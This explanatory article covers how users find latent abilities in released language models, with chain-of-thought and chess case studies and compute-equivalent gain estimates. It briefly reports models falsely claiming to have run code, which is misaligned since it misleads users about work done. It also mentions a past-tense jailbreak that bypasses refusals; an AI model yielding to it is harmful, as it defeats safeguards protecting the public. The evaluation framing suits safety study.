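# How users discover abilities in released AI models that the developers had not found

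## What users can find in a released model that its developer missed

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it on a vast collection of writing, tests it and releases it. People outside the company then put it to uses that nobody inside had tried, and now and then one of them finds that it can do something its developer did not know about. Such an ability is called a latent capability, which a released model has under the right conditions but does not show in ordinary use or in the developer's tests. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited hidden abilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after the first release.

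### From training to release

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the making of a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds a network billions or trillions of examples. For a language model the task is usually to predict the next word, and after each mistake an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine its output. In post-training, smaller rounds of training on chosen examples and on rewards shape the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The developer then adds a chat window, web search, content filters and so on. The base model is the trained network itself, without the tools and software that anyone later builds around it. (Engineers also use the term more narrowly, for the network as it stands after pre-training.)

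Developers train a language model without listing the skills it should learn. To predict the next word of recipes, court judgments and computer programs well, the model has to learn something about cooking, law and programming, but training measures only its prediction errors. The result is a broad ability to continue text, and the developer has to test the model to find out which tasks that ability covers. Chance also affects which abilities a model gains and when. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on small models, of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points at each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, at times that varied randomly. Earlier work that the paper cites had found models of the same size that either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely, depending only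 on the random starting point.

Before release, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and have people or programs attack the model to find faults. For some dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, many companies have set a capability threshold, the level at which they say stronger safeguards are required. Since tests can miss things, a cautious developer keeps a safety margin between the model's measured ability and the threshold to allow for gains found later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggested this under the name "safety buffer". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to quantify the margin, taking into account past gaps in model evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

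Companies run most of the best-known chatbots on their own computers, where they can change or withdraw them. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer cannot revise the choices made in training once the weights are public, and has trouble tracing the copies. Anything users discover about such a model after its release applies to every copy in circulation.

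### Four ways to get more from the same model

The easiest thing for users to change is the prompt, the text they type in. A language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on all the words before it, so changing the prompt changes the probabilities of everything that follows. A solved example at the top of the prompt makes a similar solution more likely. Asking the model to work step by step, the best-known discovery about OpenAI's GPT-3, gets it to write out intermediate results, and it then predicts the answer from text that includes them.

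A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. A simple scaffold for programming sends the model a task, runs the code it returns, and sends back any error message so the model can try again. Once someone publishes a scaffold, anyone can copy it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that a model's performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, and that the developer may not find it before release.

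Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than to train it. A user can apply more of it by having the model reason for longer or generate many separate answers. If a model solves a problem in 1% of tries, 100 independent tries have about a 63% chance of including at least one correct solution. This helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct one, such as a program that runs the code, a proof checker, or an expert with time to check the answers.

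Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a small set of examples. Users need either the model's weights or a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Users may also have something the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised laboratory equipment. Goemans and colleagues call the result an "asset gain" and consider its size very hard to estimate in advance.

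The elicitation gain is the rise in performance from better elicitation while the base model stays the same. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an elicitation method. If a model trained with compute C and helped by a new method scores as well as an unaided model trained with 5C, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The figure applies only to the test used. A model that has learned to use a calculator may gain a factor of five in arithmetic and nothing in translation, whereas five times the training compute would probably have improved both.

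### Revealing, creating and bypassing

Results from fine-tuning are harder to interpret than those from the other methods because fine-tuning changes the network. If a model fails at a task and then succeeds after further training, the training may have brought out an existing ability or added a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical to anyone who compares only what the model does unprompted. The difference matters for safety because a person with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

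Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found an ability that was present in a model before ordinary requests could bring it out. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. At a certain stage of training, the ordinary request failed, but the network produced small blue circles when the researchers adjusted its internal values directly. The ordinary request began to work only later. They compare this with a bilingual person who normally speaks one language, so a listener who never gives them a reason to switch will not learn of the other. The experiment used toy images, and the researchers describe the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

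*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes training that makes a language model's already reachable behaviour more frequent (elicitation) from training that changes what the model can reach (creation). A common form of training rewards good answers and penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that starts out 100,000 times less likely than its rival therefore overtakes it once its reward is higher by more than β × ln(100,000), or about 11.5β. The test score may then rise sharply, even though the model could already produce the answer. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

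A language model gives almost every string of words some probability above zero, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a finite budget of attempts and computing, which they call its "accessible support". The model already produces some behaviour reliably. Other behaviour is rare but turns up if one samples enough answers. Some lies behind a barrier, a long series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes, and some is out of reach altogether. A better score after training is consistent with any of these cases. To show that an ability was merely rare, one has to find it in the earlier model by making more attempts.

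A weakness of this distinction between revealing and creating an ability is that it depends on how many attempts a researcher can make. A researcher who can make a million attempts will call an ability revealed when someone limited to ten would call it created. Li and Liu concede that no single procedure measures accessible support. They also say that search and tools can extend a model's reach, so adding a scaffold may count as creating an ability. Developers who test for dangerous abilities generally treat the scaffold as part of elicitation, because the network is the same and others can build the same software.

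The small amount of training needed is another clue that a model already had an ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Changing so few parameters might activate an existing skill but could hardly store a new one. Donoway and colleagues measure in bits how much information training puts into a model. They add up the bits needed to encode each correct answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract the bits the finished model would need to encode the same number of fresh answers. Experiments in *Bits That Count* used this measure and found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from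 a single example.

After heavy fine-tuning, a model's success at a task is little evidence that it could do the task before. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, separately on examples of three bad habits: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out in anger, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search through many prompts had triggered only the false claims about code. When the researchers trained only 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two habits. When they trained all the parameters, this difference disappeared. These habits are tendencies rather than skills, but the same problem applies to skills.

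A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Bengio and colleagues mention that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough. A bypass reveals a gap in protection but not necessarily a new ability, because the developer may already have known that the model held the information. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods of elicitation. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, so that testers do not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The other is to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. A bypass can still lead to a discovery if the person who gets past the refusal finds the model better at the task than the developer had measured.

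### The arithmetic of missed abilities

Even a careful developer makes few attempts compared with the public. Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 reveals some ability. The chance that 5,000 test attempts all miss it is

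0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. Ten million attempts by users should reveal it about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that someone recognises a success when it happens. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If users notice only one success in 50, the 100 expected successes become two discoveries. An automatic grader detects only what its author set it up to detect.

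In practice, attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, because successes cluster. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of producing the behaviour, p₁, p₂ and so on, which makes the chance of at least one success 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They find that a few queries often account for most of that chance. In the extreme case, one phrasing in 100,000 works every time and the rest never do. Testers who try 5,000 different phrasings once each then have about a 5% chance of finding one that works, but if they make the same number of attempts by trying 100 phrasings 50 times each, their chance is only 0.1%.

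The variety of users matters as well as their number. A chemist, a chess player and a teenager send a model prompts that a test team would not write. If an ability never shows on the kinds of prompts the team writes, even five billion of them would not reveal it. Similarly, ten million near-identical requests for help with homework may reveal far less than their number suggests.

Developers can partly make up for testing fewer queries than users will send. Jones and colleagues sampled responses to each query repeatedly to estimate even very small probabilities that it would produce a given behaviour. They then used the highest probabilities to project how likely the worst query in a larger set would be to produce it. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and for misuse 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test queries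 resemble those users will send, and developers must specify the behaviour in advance, so they can't use it to forecast an ability that nobody at the company has thought of.

### Four questions for any reported discovery

A developer with many users receives more reports than it can investigate at once, so it must decide which reported discoveries are real, new and dangerous enough to act on first. Historians of the subject must similarly sort through accounts of discoveries, because an accurate account of a surprising ability may not show that the developer missed anything. Four questions distinguish the accounts that do show this from those that don't.

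An ability that users discover months after a model's release may not have been present in the original version, because companies replace models without changing the product name and add tools to them. The best evidence that it was present is a success with the original version. Anyone who kept the files of an open-weight model can test this, but a closed model can be tested only if the company still offers the old version.

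A developer's silence about an ability is only weak evidence that the developer was unaware of it, since companies keep many internal results to themselves. A published negative result also has limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. A developer may have tested for an ability and missed it because the test used a plain prompt and no tools.

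Before crediting users with finding an ability, it is necessary to check that an outsider found it, because employees, contractors and partners with early access also publish surprising results. A developer's own later research shows that its first tests were incomplete, but not that users found what those tests missed. Credit is often divided, as when a company publishes a method and a user applies it to a problem the company had not considered.

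A single impressive transcript is weak evidence of an ability, because it may be luck, the best of a thousand attempts, or largely the work of the person typing. To reproduce the result, someone else needs the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and any scaffold, as well as the number of attempts the discoverer made. Without that number, a failed replication is weak evidence too, because an ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of not appearing in 1,000.

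## 2020 to 2023: step-by-step reasoning and chess in the GPT-3 family

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and began letting selected outsiders use it over the internet that summer. The model had 175 billion parameters, 116 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reported that GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only 29% of two-digit multiplications. In these tests, the model had to give its answer without first writing out any steps.

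### Sums in AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the company Latitude, players typed whatever they liked and a language model continued the story. The best model available, Dragon, was a version of GPT-3. In July 2020, a few players who discussed the game on 4chan, an anonymous message board, had its characters do arithmetic. According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), the model failed most simple arithmetic problems when asked directly, but could solve them if the player set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

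Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with early access to GPT-3, collected the original posts in an *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. It includes 4chan screenshots of players talking to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese animated series, and to Lilly, a character from the game *Katawa Shoujo*, as well as two posts from 17 July 2020 by a Twitter user, kleptid. The Atlantic told the story in April 2026. *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of that article, describes one player's reasoning that a model built from human language will give sensible answers only to someone who talks to it like a person.

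Also on 17 July, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3's users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Different prompts also improved on several low scores in OpenAI's own paper. GPT-3 had done no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but users later got it above 70% with other prompts. Putting commas in long numbers greatly improved its arithmetic, because it changed how the software split up the digits before passing them to the network. For translation from French, just labelling each language worked better than OpenAI's ten example translations.

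Gwern's rule works better as a warning that a few failures prove little than as a strict rule. Taken strictly, it would mean that no number of failures counts against an ability, since there is always another prompt to try.

Dragon was a modified version of GPT-3, which complicates the players' evidence. Latitude had trained it further on adventure stories, gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of each game, and altered some of its next-word probabilities. To stop people from using the game to get general access to GPT-3, the company had the older GPT-2 write the first reply in a custom game. These changes seem mostly to have made the model worse. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would fail. When Douglas Summers-Stay tried the failed questions on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Gwern credits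 the step-by-step discovery to people using GPT-3 directly as well as to the players, so Latitude's extra training is unlikely to explain the ability.

Later that summer Zachary Robertson posted a more deliberate experiment, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), on the forum LessWrong. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, taking off the first number, adding it to a running total, and repeating with the rest. Robertson first asked the model how it would do this. It explained the first step badly but recovered after further prompting. Robertson then used two separate sessions, one to return the first item of the remaining list and the other to keep the total. The model struggled with larger additions, and in a full run Robertson had to retry twice when it gave no answer. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and thought anyone patient could reproduce the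 results in an hour.

Other people had less success. One reader pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled reply. Another LessWrong user offered a character $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, but the model tended to write something like "Bob writes the answer on the blackboard" without giving the answer.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model of this type does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. To answer 13 × 17 immediately, it has to get to 221 within that amount. If it first writes that 13 × 10 is 130 and that 13 × 7 is 91, each of those results is easier to predict, and it then only has to add two numbers it has already written. Gwern describes the model's output as a working memory, which GPT-3 otherwise lacked.

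Gwern also gives a simple model of the gain. Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability P, and that any error ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then Pⁿ. For five steps,

0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

If a problem takes five steps and each must be correct, cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%. Gwern guesses that a model might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much without writing out the steps. If so, writing them out provides a large compute-equivalent gain.

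The same formula suggests why the trick did little for small models. If a model gets each step right only half the time, it solves a five-step problem in 3% of attempts, even if it writes out every step. Gwern put the minimum size for the trick to work at about 80 billion parameters. Smaller models have since learned to work step by step, but with special training that nobody had given them in 2020. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, whereas a model that misunderstands the question will get several steps wrong together, and a model that notices a mistake can correct it.

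GPT-3 didn't write out its working unprompted, even though doing so helped it a lot. Gwern speculates that this is because people seldom show their working in the text the model learned to imitate. A question on a web page is usually followed directly by its answer. On this account, the prompt had to make a different kind of text likely, such as a scene in which a patient character explains a sum to someone.

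The steps a model writes need not be a true record of how it reached its answer. According to Lara Translate's summary, The Atlantic's article describes the steps as an imitation of reasoning and notes that they sometimes have no real connection with the final solution. This matters to anyone who reads a model's steps to find out what it is doing, but it doesn't change which problems GPT-3 could solve, because an answer can be correct however the model reached it.

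### Researchers measure the effect

The first academic version, *Show Your Work*, came in November 2021. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, most of them at Google, had models write intermediate results to a "scratchpad" before answering, and tested this on long addition, polynomials and predicting what a computer program would do. A month earlier, OpenAI had published GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with worked solutions. OpenAI's best system, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check the answers, solved 55% of them, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

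In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google posted *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the method its usual name. They put a few problems with worked solutions at the top of the prompt and left the network unchanged. With eight such examples, Google's largest model, PaLM, slightly outscored OpenAI's fine-tuned system on GSM8K.

In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" before each answer and used the same wording for arithmetic, logic puzzles and symbol manipulation. They used text-davinci-002, a later GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. One of their tests, MultiArith, consists of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

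| Work | Model | Test | Answer at once | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, 137 billion parameters, examples in the prompt | Polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Nye and colleagues | Same model, fine-tuned | Polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3 family, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
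| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |

On GSM8K, adding one fixed sentence to the prompt brought text-davinci-002 most of the way to the score it reached with eight worked examples. This result answers an objection to the early transcripts. A commenter on Robertson's post had worried that the most widely shared cases would be those where it was hardest to see how much of the work the human had done in the prompt. Robertson had supplied much of the structure by splitting the task between two sessions and steering the model when it went wrong. The fixed sentence was the same for every GSM8K problem and contained no information about any particular one, so the solutions must have come from the model.

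The scores are weaker evidence about the model that the players had used, because OpenAI had given text-davinci-002 further training. Gwern lists such training among the ways to make a model write out its steps, so part of the 61-point rise on MultiArith may come from abilities that OpenAI strengthened after 2020. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer run the newer tests on it.

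By September 2022, OpenAI was itself recommending the method. Its guide *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) gives developers three options when GPT-3 fails a task: look for a better prompt, fine-tune the model on thousands of examples, or conclude that the model can't do the task. For tasks involving logic, the guide recommends prompting techniques, including Kojima's sentence, and warns against assuming that the model's abilities are the same in every context. Practitioners had also used the method beyond arithmetic. *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, an undated post, uses it to judge whether a software product would suit startups.

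### The dispute over credit

The scratchpad paper appeared about 16 months after the players' posts, Wei and colleagues' paper about 18 months after them, and Kojima's about 22. Gwern regards the academic versions as rediscoveries and says that EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had made the same rediscovery earlier. Robertson, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, remembered little of the episode when The Atlantic covered it and, according to Lara Translate, had no interest in fame.

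Some of Gwern's sympathisers go further. Virtual Uncle's blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did* alleges that Wei and colleagues initially claimed to be the originators, then quietly softened the wording after people produced the old screenshots. The post quotes only three words from the supposed original, "first to demonstrate", and nothing from the revised version. It also dates Robertson's experiment to mid-2021, a year late, so it is poor evidence for the charge.

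Much of the disagreement comes from treating several contributions as one. Researchers had trained models on written-out solutions since at least 2017, when Ling and colleagues did so for algebra problems. In 2020 the players found that a model already on sale would produce such solutions when prompted the right way. Wei and colleagues then measured the effect across tasks and model sizes, and Kojima and colleagues showed that it needed hardly any prompting skill. The players have a good claim to the discovery itself, but OpenAI could not have learned from a screenshot of Holo getting a multiplication right that the method would triple its model's score on a standard test.

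OpenAI probably had not found that GPT-3 could do better by reasoning step by step. Its 2020 paper reported that GPT-3 did poorly at multi-digit multiplication, but the prompt left the model no room to write out its working. Outsiders later overturned that result with the same family of models, which is stronger evidence than if OpenAI had published nothing on the subject. Someone at the company may have tried a longer prompt and not written about it, but OpenAI had good commercial reasons to advertise such an ability, and the earliest public demonstrations came from its customers and from players of a customer's game.

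### Web pages in GPT-3, and what a developer can predict

Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research before leaving to co-found Anthropic, has described another ability that the company learned about from a user. His account, given at a conference on generative AI, appears in a news report quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes, *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023). Amodei said that during training, OpenAI noticed GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python code, neither of which it had anticipated. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build web pages in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities.

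Amodei did not name the user in the quoted passage, but it may well have been Sharif Shameem, whose demonstrations were among the best known in the summer of 2020. Shameem typed requests such as "5 buttons, each with a random color", and GPT-3 wrote code to display the result in a browser. The code often worked immediately or after small repairs.

OpenAI already knew that the model could write some code. In an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Amodei also recalled how much its Python had surprised him. OpenAI might have guessed from this that the model could write some JavaScript too, since both languages are common on the web pages it learned from. The surprise was how useful the result was. Someone could describe a small web page in English and get one, which OpenAI had evidently not tried, or not tried enough. Amodei's remark comes years after the event, and "a million"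 is plainly a round number, but he was an insider with little to gain from the admission, and evidence this good about what a developer did not know is rare.

Why should the builders of a model be in this position? Amodei and colleagues at Anthropic gave a general answer in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The error that training reduces, known as the loss, measures how badly a model predicts text on average, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. OpenAI had found in 2020 that the loss L follows roughly

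L = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the training compute, a is a constant and b is about 0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. A developer can forecast this before spending the money, and the forecast is a good reason to spend it.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, however, and a specific skill may barely affect it. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can type anything into a language model, so the developer does not know in advance which skills to check for.

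*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such jumps come from how the tests are scored. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers hides gradual progress on the parts of each answer. By Gwern's formula, if accuracy on each part of a five-part answer rises from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, so steady progress on the parts can look like a sudden jump. If so, developers who measure partial success could foresee more than Ganguli and colleagues suggest.

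This criticism applies to arithmetic, where the developer knows which task to score and how to divide it. A finer scale would not have helped OpenAI discover the ability behind Shameem's buttons, because the tests did not include that task. OpenAI needed someone to think of asking the model to do it.

### Chess in September 2023

For three years after GPT-3's release, language models were known for playing chess badly. Grant Slatton, a programmer, tried to build a chess player from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and expected a rating of around 1000, that of a casual player. He described the board to GPT-4 at length and used chain-of-thought prompting, which had greatly improved language models' arithmetic. GPT-4 still lost badly to a program that looked only one move ahead.

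On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older kind of model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player. The prompt looked like the record of a grandmaster game in standard notation, and the model had to supply the next move. Slatton didn't describe the board or explain the rules.

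In the set-up described in *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), the text given to the model begins with a heading like those in game databases. It names Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, and is followed by the moves so far. After White's first move, e4, the model predicts e5, the usual reply. The program adds e5 to the record, the opponent moves, and the model gets the whole game again, now ending with the opponent's move. Carlini, a security researcher, thought the famous names made little difference but did not test this.

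The rating rests on a fair number of games. The Elo system predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings. A player rated A should score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

per game against one rated B, with a draw counting as half a point. At 1800 the model should take about 64% of the points from an opponent rated 1700 and 24% from one rated 2000. Slatton found that it readily beat the chess program Stockfish at level 4, nominally 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, nominally 2000. Another user repeated the win over level 4 and published the code. Adam Karvonen, a programmer, then ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also arrived at about 1800.

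In Karvonen's games, 99.7% of about 8,000 moves were legal. The model made about 44 moves per game, so if the errors were independent, about one game in eight would contain an illegal move (0.997⁴⁴ ≈ 0.88). Carlini counted at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one. At Karvonen's error rate, the chance of that over even 2,000 moves is about one in 400, so the difference probably comes from the software, the settings or the types of position that came up.

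Small software details could affect how well a model appeared to play. Chess notation writes kingside castling as O-O and queenside castling as O-O-O. In one of Carlini's games, a human opponent castled kingside, and the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. Adding a space after the move fixed the problem. A less careful tester might have recorded this as a failure to understand the rules.

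The model was probably repeating openings it had memorised, but it also played well in a few dozen games that Carlini took into positions with no precedent online. One sceptic in Slatton's thread gave away pieces and made awkward moves to create chaos, and the model made no illegal moves in that game.

However, the model was predicting the move a player would make, which is not always the best one. When Carlini began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model replied with the same terrible move for Black. Human opponents often do the same to join in the joke.

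Carlini tested this further with puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site. He first gave the model the moves from the real game that had led to each puzzle, then replaced them with a different legal sequence that reached the same position through absurd play. With the absurd moves, the model solved only half as many puzzles. The history would make no difference to a conventional chess program. Carlini suggested that the absurd moves might lead the model to imitate weak players, or might disrupt its internal representation of the board.

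Karvonen's later work at least partly supports the first explanation. For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), he trained a much smaller network only on records of chess games. He could read the position of the pieces and an estimate of the players' skill from the network's internal values. Shifting those values towards high skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times, so such a network can evidently play better than it does by default. It is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in OpenAI's far larger model.

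### Why the chat models had seemed unable to play

Slatton's explanation was that the post-training that turns a language model into a chatbot had suppressed or damaged GPT-4's earlier ability to play chess. This cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also been trained to follow instructions. The more obvious difference was that users could give gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct an unfinished game record and have it continue the record, whereas a chat model receives the same record as a message to answer.

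In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared how well a range of models played chess in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct again played well against Stockfish's weakest setting, while the company's newer chat models and several open-weight models played terribly. Some of the open-weight models continued text rather than chatting, so the chat format could not fully explain the poor play. Dynomight suspected that OpenAI had used more or better chess games in training.

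In a second post that month, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight got much better play from GPT-4o, a chat model. Giving the model a few examples of positions and good replies helped, as did having it write out the whole game so far before adding its move. Repeating the game in effect turned the task into continuing a text. The improvement suggests that much of the skill had survived the chat training, but that ordinary conversation did not bring it out.

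OpenAI probably knew about the skill before Slatton did. Within hours of the discovery, people noticed that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and suggested that the company had trained for it. The test is weak evidence, because the collection accepted contributions from outside the company, and the test's inclusion does not show that OpenAI ran it on this model, let alone trained on chess to improve the result.

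Two other pieces of evidence are much stronger. Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had already put GPT-4 at around 1800 Elo in a reply on Twitter, adding that nothing seemed to have been published on it. Slatton had been unable to reconcile this with GPT-4's dismal play, and believed it only after seeing the new model. Then in December 2023 OpenAI researchers disclosed, in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues), that GPT-4's training data included chess games in standard notation, limited to games by players rated 1800 or higher. The disclosure concerns GPT-4 rather than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but a company that selected chess games for one model probably had some idea that a closely related model might play.

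The chess case is a better example of a product hiding an ability from the public than of a developer missing one. Outsiders did discover the ability independently, and others reproduced it within days on the model OpenAI had just released. But an OpenAI employee had already posted a correct figure in a Twitter reply, with no games or prompt to support it, while the public spent months testing chat models and concluding that they could not play.

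The prompting tricks of these years have since become part of how companies build models, so users no longer have to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025) that developers now train models on problems with automatically checkable answers, which teaches the models to break a problem into intermediate calculations.

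## 2023 to 2026: measuring how much outsiders improve a finished model

By 2023, researchers and hobbyists had published many ways to improve a finished language model, but they had tested them on different tasks. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen of these methods and converted the improvements into compute-equivalent gains where published results allowed.

### Converting a gain into training compute

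The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute an unaided model would need to match the improved model's score.

C′ is hard to measure because nobody trains a new model just to find it. Davidson and colleagues looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement had beaten a larger one without it, which gives a minimum for C′. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, OpenAI had a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters write 100 answers to each question and used a second trained model to pick the best. The combination beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

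In some other cases they assumed that a score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in training compute. If ten times the compute adds g points and the enhancement adds h, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(h/g).

Suppose a tenfold rise in training compute adds 10 points on a test and a scaffold adds 7. The scaffold then matches about a fivefold rise in training compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5). On a test where ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 7 points would match a rise of more than 3,000-fold (10^3.5). So a very large figure may mean that the enhancement is powerful, or that extra training compute raises scores on that test only slightly.

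The survey covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. These are some of its estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
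| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

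Most of the methods scored above 5, and many above 20. The extra training was cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million. The cheapest fine-tuning in the survey took less than 0.01% of the original compute, which at that scale would cost under $5,000. Running the model afterwards is often the expensive part, which matters much less to someone who needs only one good answer than to a company serving millions of customers.

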